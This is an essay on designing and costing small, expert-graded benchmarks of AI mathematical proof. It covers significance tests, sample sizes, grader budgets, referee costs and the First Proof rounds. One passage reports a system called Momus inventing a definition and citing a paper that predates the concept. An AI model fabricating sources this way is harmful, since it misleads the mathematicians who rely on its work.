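| Humanize (0) | 9–0 | 0.004 |

Two systems must differ on at least six problems for the gap between them to pass the 5% level. Six differences that all favor the same system give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, while five give 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. If one system solves nine of ten problems and another solves four, the gap is still not significant. Five systems allow ten pairwise comparisons, so anyone who picks out the largest gap afterwards should require a lower p-value.

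In its October announcement, First Proof wrote that more compute can "significantly improve" on a single query to GPT-6 Astra. The improvement may be large enough to matter to a mathematician, but the scores don't show that it is statistically significant. In June, ProofCouncil also beat its main model 2–0 on the nine problems that both answered. Combining the two rounds gives 4–0 or 5–1 (p = 0.13 or 0.22), and is more defensible here than adding up total scores because each comparison stays within one problem. In October, ProofCouncil also called GPT-6 Astra Pro and models from Anthropic and Google, so compute wasn't the only difference.

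The systems may still differ in quality, because a test with so few problems would usually miss a real difference. For a practical decision, it may be more useful to estimate the probability that one system is better. Bowyer and colleagues' simpler Bayesian method, which ignores the pairing, gives a probability of about 84% that ProofCouncil is better than GPT-6 Astra. Someone might reasonably use that estimate to choose between two systems that cost the same, but a scientific claim should wait for stronger evidence.

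How many problems would be enough? Suppose one system's true success rate is 70% and another's is 90%, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If each system gets its own problems, the number needed for each is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.7)²,

which is about 60. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Shared problems can reduce the number. If the better system solves everything the weaker one does, 40 problems would produce eight differences on average, and a chance of about 84% of getting at least the six that the test requires. If each system often succeeds where the other fails, sharing problems saves little. They still ensure that neither system got an easier set.

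### Splitting the budget

An organiser with a fixed budget can pay for more problems or for more graders per solution. Let n be the number of problems and m the number of graders per solution. The *problem variance*, P, measures how much the quality of a system's solutions varies from one problem to another. The *grader variance*, G, measures how much different graders' marks for the same solution vary. The variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, is

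P/n + G/(nm).

More problems reduce both terms, but more graders reduce only the second. Now let C be the cost of each problem, including finding it, checking it and running the system, and c the cost of one grading. A budget B pays for n = B/(C + mc) problems. Substituting this gives

variance = (P + G/m)(C + mc)/B = (PC + Gc + Pcm + GC/m)/B.

Only Pcm and GC/m depend on the number of graders. The first grows with m, the second shrinks, and their product stays the same, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting Pcm = GC/m gives the best number of graders:

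m = √(CG / cP).

The 40 solutions at the start of this section can supply the variances, if they are one system's answers to 40 problems and a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The grader variance is half the average squared difference between the two marks. The graders differ on 20% of solutions, so it is 0.10. One grader's marks have a total variance of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, which leaves 0.1475 for the problems. If a problem costs as much as six gradings, the best number of graders is √(6 × 0.10/0.1475), or about two. With a budget equal to the cost of 240 gradings, the choices are:

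| Graders per solution | Problems affordable | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 8.5 points |
| 2 | 30 | 8.1 points |
| 3 | 26 | 8.3 points |
| 4 | 24 | 8.5 points |

The standard error hardly changes with small changes in the number of graders per solution, so organisers needn't worry much about the exact number. The budget matters more, although it has to quadruple to halve the standard error. If organisers test four systems on every problem, each extra grader per solution adds four gradings per problem instead of one, and the best number of graders per solution falls to about one.

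Using two graders is still worthwhile, because with only one, nobody can measure disagreement or notice a careless verdict. A claim that a system solved a particular problem also needs more support than an average score does. The formula assumes that graders' errors are independent. If the same two lenient people grade all 30 problems, their leniency raises the score, and adding problems won't reduce that bias. First Proof avoided this by using different referees for each problem. Where an LLM judge did some of the grading, its errors need the separate correction described earlier.

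### Reading a small test as case studies

A large test can measure the wrong thing very precisely. A thousand Hardy-Weinberg problems would give a narrow interval but no evidence about unfamiliar domains. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence of *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures what its makers claim. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They note that a small, well-designed set of tasks can be more valid than a large one. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns reviewers that a benchmark's wide use doesn't make it valid.

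Bean and colleagues recommend studying a system's errors to see whether it failed because it lacked the ability being tested or for some other reason. With ten problems and written referee reports, organisers can do this for every solution, and they often learn more from it than from the total score.

For Problem 7 of First Proof's June round, Sucharit Sarkar defined a geometric object built from the ways of joining up the letters of a word with arcs, and asked whether one can always shrink it continuously to a point. Sarkar wrote in advance that the definition seemed completely new and that the challenge was to understand it. The contributors had spent two or three hours trying to prove a related property before they found a counterexample. All four systems found counterexamples and passed, including Momus, which solved no other problem. These passes are better evidence of reasoning about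 unfamiliar concepts than three systems' passes on Problem 2, where they could adapt a published proof, but a pass on either problem adds one point to a score. Problem 7 is also only one problem, and it was easy for people who had grasped the definition.

On Problem 8, the contributors predicted that a good system would probably see that the answer was yes and construct the required map, but would have only a 40% to 50% chance of verifying it properly. Three systems argued for the right answer, but none gave an acceptable proof. One of them spent a long time on easy material and covered the crucial step in a vague paragraph. Momus tried to prove that the answer was no. These failures are more informative because the contributors had identified the hard step before anyone saw the solutions.

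Failed attempts with the same score can be very different. On Problem 10, ProofCouncil had the right approach, and one referee estimated that an expert could repair the proof in two days to a week. Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that concept in this setting. A mathematician might find ProofCouncil's attempt useful, but Momus's would only waste their time.

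A single well-documented success is enough to show that a system can do something, such as find a new approach to a research problem, but not how often it will. A single failure is weaker evidence that the system can't, because it might have succeeded on a second attempt. Jiang and colleagues likewise don't treat the research cases in their survey as an estimate of AI's success rate across the field or as a ranking of systems.

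People who read a test this way may remember the striking cases and choose the ones that suit their argument. Organisers can guard against this by writing a few questions in advance and answering them for every solution, so that nobody can leave out inconvenient cases. They can ask whether the system reached the right conclusion, supplied the step that the contributor had named as the hard one, invented a source, and admitted any gaps. The answers are still judgements about ten problems.

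Testers also have to finalize the list of problems before the test. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announcements of AI solving open problems are "a numerator without a denominator", since outsiders don't know how many problems the system tried and failed to solve. On their own set of 68 open problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and the other four systems solved none. This is weak evidence for ranking the systems, because a 2–0 split has a p-value of 0.50. The two solutions are still very useful as case studies, since the model solved open problems without human guidance and Lean checked the proofs.

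## What it costs and why it is rarely done

Referee reports are the most informative product of a small test and the most expensive. First Proof has published its computing bills, but anyone calculating the full cost of a similar test also has to estimate what people's time is worth.

### Grading

In June, 30 referees spent two days on 39 solutions. If they worked eight hours a day, they spent 480 hours in total, or about 12 per solution. Two or three referees read each solution, so each report took roughly four to six hours, including the time to learn the problem. At $150 an hour, the grading would cost $72,000. Abouzaid and colleagues put the computing cost for all four systems at about $9,100, plus less than $35 for rented servers.

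The eight-hour day and the $150 hourly rate are both assumptions. First Proof probably paid much less, since it gave each referee only "modest research funding". The $150 is meant to be the market price of the same work. Mercor, a company that hires experts to write and grade material for AI developers, advertises an average rate of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that 60% to 70% of Mercor's revenue goes to the experts, so an hour of work at that rate would cost the client about $123 to $143. Specialists who can referee research mathematics are rarer than Mercor's average expert and may cost more.

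| Hourly rate | Six-hour day | Eight-hour day | Ten-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $86 | $31,000 | $41,300 | $51,600 |
| $150 | $54,000 | $72,000 | $90,000 |
| $250 | $90,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

Even the lowest figure is more than three times the computing bill, and the gap is growing. OpenAI's entry cost $117 to run in June and $36 in October, while the refereeing still took 30 people two days. Siege left five problems blank in October, so if the other systems answered everything, the referees had 45 solutions to grade, with about 10.7 hours of their combined time for each. On the same assumptions, grading OpenAI's October entry, which cost $36 to run, took $16,000 worth of the referees' time.

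Adding one more system to the June test would have meant ten more solutions. At the average of 12.3 hours each, grading them would have cost about $18,500. Computing would have added between $117 and $4,799, based on the systems that took part. The grading estimate is probably too high, because a referee has to learn each problem only once. If that takes four of a referee's 16 hours, the remaining time is 9.2 hours per solution, and grading the extra system would cost about $13,800. First Proof added a fifth system in October without adding referees or days, but organisers can't keep doing this without hurrying the referees.

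### The rest of the budget

The table shows the estimated cost of a test like June's, with ten problems and four systems. The computing cost and the number of referees and days come from First Proof. The other quantities are guesses, which an organiser should replace with their own figures.

| Item | Basis | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the problems | 15 candidates, 16 hours each | $36,000 |
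| Refereeing the human solutions | 15 solutions, 8 hours each | $18,000 |
| Screening for overlap | 15 candidates, 4 hours each | $9,000 |
| Computing | June's bill | $9,100 |
| Grading | 30 referees, 16 hours each | $72,000 |
| Travel for the referees | 30 people, $1,000 each | $30,000 |
| Editing | 4 editors, 60 hours each | $36,000 |
| Publication | 40 hours | $6,000 |
| Total | | $216,100 |

The total falls to about $141,000 at $86 an hour and rises to about $334,000 at $250. The first line covers writing up the proof and the advance statement, but not the research, which the contributors have already done. The estimate includes fifteen candidates because some may fail the screening. Gilbert recalls that First Proof's contributors prepared about 20.

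Skipping the refereeing of human solutions to save money would be a false economy. Refereeing one solution costs $1,200 in this budget, while grading four systems' answers to a faulty problem costs about $7,400. Faults are common even in expert work, as Epoch AI found with FrontierMath.

First Proof spent much less cash than this because many people worked unpaid. Moskowitz reports that its editors and directors received no pay, and academic institutes hosted its meetings. The contributors debated whether problem writers should be paid. Gilbert notes that mathematicians usually do such work for free, except perhaps for travel and food, but that a business would pay for it and the data is very valuable. Writing, editing and publication make up $78,000 of the budget, and an organiser outside a university can't count on getting them free.

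The budget also leaves out a human comparison group. The design suggested earlier, with 30 attempts of up to 16 hours each, would cost up to $72,000 in pay, plus about $55,000 to grade the 30 additional proofs. Cheaper groups have less time to work, as in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, which offered each participant $150 for 4.5 hours, or $33 an hour, plus a share of a $10,000 prize pool.

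### What other tests paid

*Humanity's Last Exam* had a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in the published version. It also offered co-authorship to everyone who had a question accepted, which may have been worth more to an academic than $500.

Epoch AI's job advertisements apparently offered $300 to $1,000 per FrontierMath problem, depending on quality. A writer who spent two days on a problem would earn at most about $60 an hour. AI companies pay more for similar skills. According to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering PhD-level questions, which took about two hours each, and OpenAI used the answers to improve its models. Mercor has advertised $60 to $70 an hour for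 people with PhDs in biology or the social sciences.

The $21,600 per problem in the budget above is much higher than these prices, but they cover only writing a question or an answer. A short answer costs almost nothing to mark, so the same question can be used on dozens of models, while experts must read a new proof from every system. Other tests that use experts to judge long answers cost just as much. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model, at more than an hour each, would cost about $300,000 at $150 an hour.

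### Why so few people do it

These tests are rare. Castelvecchi described First Proof's June round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Cost alone can't explain this. Mercor says it pays its experts about $2 million a day, so the whole budget above is less than it pays them in three hours.

Finding graders is a bigger obstacle. First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to confirm three referees for each problem. Problems are easier to find. When ProofCouncil's team asked mathematicians for practice problems, it received 30 within days. Most researchers have an unpublished result or two, but only a few people can judge any given one. Journals also struggle to find reviewers, and *Just Ask the Model* reports that in some fields submissions are growing faster than reviewers can handle, partly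 because AI makes papers easier to write. AI companies want the same specialists, and anyone they pay may then have a conflict of interest.

Lauren Williams told Scientific American that grading an AI solution is a "painful, thankless task". Some of June's correct answers were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Of the 39 solutions, 22 failed, so if all took equally long to grade, the referees spent more than half their time on proofs that nobody will use.

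Referees get little in return. Academic careers depend mainly on publishing new results, and First Proof keeps its referees' names secret, so they can't easily claim public credit for the work. Contributors get more, because they can still publish their theorem, but they have to keep it secret until the test and turn down paid work for AI companies for several months.

The results also go out of date quickly, so a researcher who spends six months organising a test may publish a result about systems that few people still use. First Proof's problems can be used for only one round, and the best score rose from six to nine out of ten in four months. Gilbert's own problem depended on a difficult step in combinatorics that public models struggled with in the spring. By the June test, OpenAI had announced so many results in that field that she expected the step to present little difficulty. In October,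 OpenAI released its papers on 372 open problems two days before First Proof's referees met. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Automated tests are the obvious alternative, and the October release shows why. At 12 hours per problem, reading one solution to each of the 372 problems would take experts nearly 4,500 hours and cost about $670,000, even if the papers were as short as First Proof's. A proof checker can check any number of solutions once someone has translated them into its language.

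But automation moves much of the cost to the start of the project. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the main cost of its open-problems collection is paying mathematicians, because writing the problems and the programs that check solutions takes a lot of work. Suppose writing a checking program takes 40 hours per problem, or $60,000 for ten problems. If the programs save $18,500 in grading per system, they pay for themselves with the fourth system. Someone who plans to test 20 systems should use automatic checking if the domain allows it.

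In many domains, programs can't check the answers. Epoch AI acknowledges that its collection of program-checked problems favours those that ask for a concrete object or algorithm, and that AI may be especially good at these. It also guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the programs could accept. The collection can't replace an expert who reads an argument about, say, an invented legal code, though these limits don't make it a bad test.

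Real-world trials are a better use of money than expert grading when the question is whether to deploy a system, and they are enough for most purchasing decisions. A company that wants AI to write its engineering reports will learn more from testing it on 20 real reports than on ten theorems. But when a trial fails, it may be unclear whether the system reasoned badly, lacked a fact or mishandled a tool. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to keep reasoning tests, though it also recommends more real-world ones. Success can be just as ambiguous, because the system may have needed only familiar methods. Expert grading is worth its price when somebody needs to know whether a system can produce a sound argument in an area without precedent, and when being wrong about that would cost far more than $200,000.

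### Borrowing judges: the 2025 olympiad

Testers can save money by using judges who are already at work. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the coordinators who mark the students' answers also marked some AI companies' answers for the first time. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that they applied the same criteria and that its Gemini Deep Think system solved five of the six problems perfectly, scoring 35 points out of 42. The Olympiad already had the markers, the marking scheme and a comparison group of 641 students.

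The official marking did not cover how the answers were produced. According to The Himalaya Times (2025), the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. OpenAI also announced results on the same problems, but three former medallists, not the official coordinators, had graded its proofs. Readers of the two companies' announcements could easily have missed this difference.

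The arrangement continued in 2026. GMA Network reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced full marks that July. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and that just seven of the 666 students had perfect scores. An olympiad can no longer distinguish between the best systems, and its problems, though new, have always been of a familiar type.

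Organisers could instead recruit olympiad markers without using olympiad problems. These markers are used to judging unexpected arguments against an agreed scheme, and grading answers in an invented domain takes the same skill. A group of them could stay on for two days after a contest to grade answers about a new rule system, with the organisers running the AI systems themselves. Journals are a worse source of free judging, because sending them AI papers as a test would make more work for unpaid reviewers who are already overworked and haven't agreed to it.

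### Sharing, shrinking and sampling

Several organisations could share a bank of problems. Writing, refereeing and screening cost $63,000 in the budget above, so three groups that used the same ten problems would pay $21,000 each. There are enough willing contributors for a larger bank: *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* mentions Benchmarks in Leipzig, a set of 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. But the groups would have to test at nearly the same time, because a problem is no longer secret once one of them has sent it to a commercial model. A bank of unpublished theorems also becomes less useful as contributors publish their results, and one leak could make the whole bank unusable. Problems in invented domains stay usable for longer because nobody is waiting to publish them.

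Running small batches at regular intervals doesn't reduce the cost per problem. Grading four systems on five problems still takes about 245 hours, or $37,000. But small batches let organisers reuse their software, instructions and contacts, and the results are less out of date. First Proof's third batch took from August to mid-October, according to its *Third Batch* page. Organisers can also combine the batches later if the rules stay the same, but First Proof has so far been unable to do this because it changed its grading.

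It also ran a cheaper experiment over the summer, posting a few problems at a time and releasing the solutions a week later. It asked participants for full transcripts but did not check their answers or whether they had worked without human help. This is a good way to try out problems and instructions, but the results can't show what a system did alone.

Grading only a sample saves the most on large tests. At 12 hours per solution, having experts grade 500 solutions would cost $900,000, while grading 100 of them would cost $180,000. Language models can grade the rest for very little money. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, three cheap models agreed with human pass-or-fail verdicts about as often as two leading models did, for as little as a hundredth of the cost. All the models were given a correct proof and a rubric for each problem. The comparison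 used 200 olympiad-level solutions, so it could have missed a difference of several percentage points. A new domain may also be harder for cheap models than for expensive ones. Since the experts' time is the main expense, an organiser might as well pay for a leading model.

Penalties for wrong answers, like those First Proof introduced in October, can save money on a test of any size by encouraging AI systems to leave problems blank. Siege left five problems blank, which saved the referees about 53 hours of work, worth $8,000.

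### Who pays

AI companies can easily afford these tests, but they also have the most to gain from good scores. First Proof took donations from them and also sought money from foundations to test academic teams' systems. By October, it also had support from Google.org and from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Having several donors helps because the organisers can offend one without losing all their funding. Anthropic donated in June without entering a system, and the one it entered in October solved three problems out of ten. A donor's poor result is more reassuring about a test's independence than a good one, though it isn't proof.

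Foundation grants could cover the whole cost. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, one of First Proof's supporters, offers grants of $100,000 to $1 million for 12 to 24 months of work. The largest grant would pay for four tests at the full prices above, but the fund gives grants only for mathematics, and its founding donor is a trading firm.

Epoch AI instead withholds part of FrontierMath from OpenAI and compares a model's score on that part with its score on the rest. In the easier tiers, OpenAI has all 290 problems, and Epoch AI withholds only the solutions to 53. In the hardest tier, it withholds 20 of the 48 problems along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the held-out set and 52% of the rest in the easier tiers, and 55% of the held-out set and 25% of the rest in the hardest tier. The gaps point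 in opposite directions and neither is statistically significant, so there is no sign of cheating. But with only 20 held-out problems in the hardest tier, the check could miss a modest advantage. In the easier tiers, it also can't show whether having the problem statements helped, because OpenAI has all of them.

Epoch AI kept ownership of its open-problems collection and sells anyone access to the checking programs. When the project launched in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. The collection has no stored answers to leak, but a buyer can check as many attempts as it likes, which may help it find solutions that its competitors would miss. Scores from buyers and non-buyers therefore need separate labels.

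A fixed entry fee would be simpler than donations. If every company paid the same amount, about $18,500, to have its system graded, nobody would owe a favour. Foundations could pay for teams that can't afford the fee. The organisers should collect it before the test and reserve the right to publish whatever the outcome. In June, First Proof admitted only teams that agreed in advance to let it publish their outputs, logs and code on June 10.
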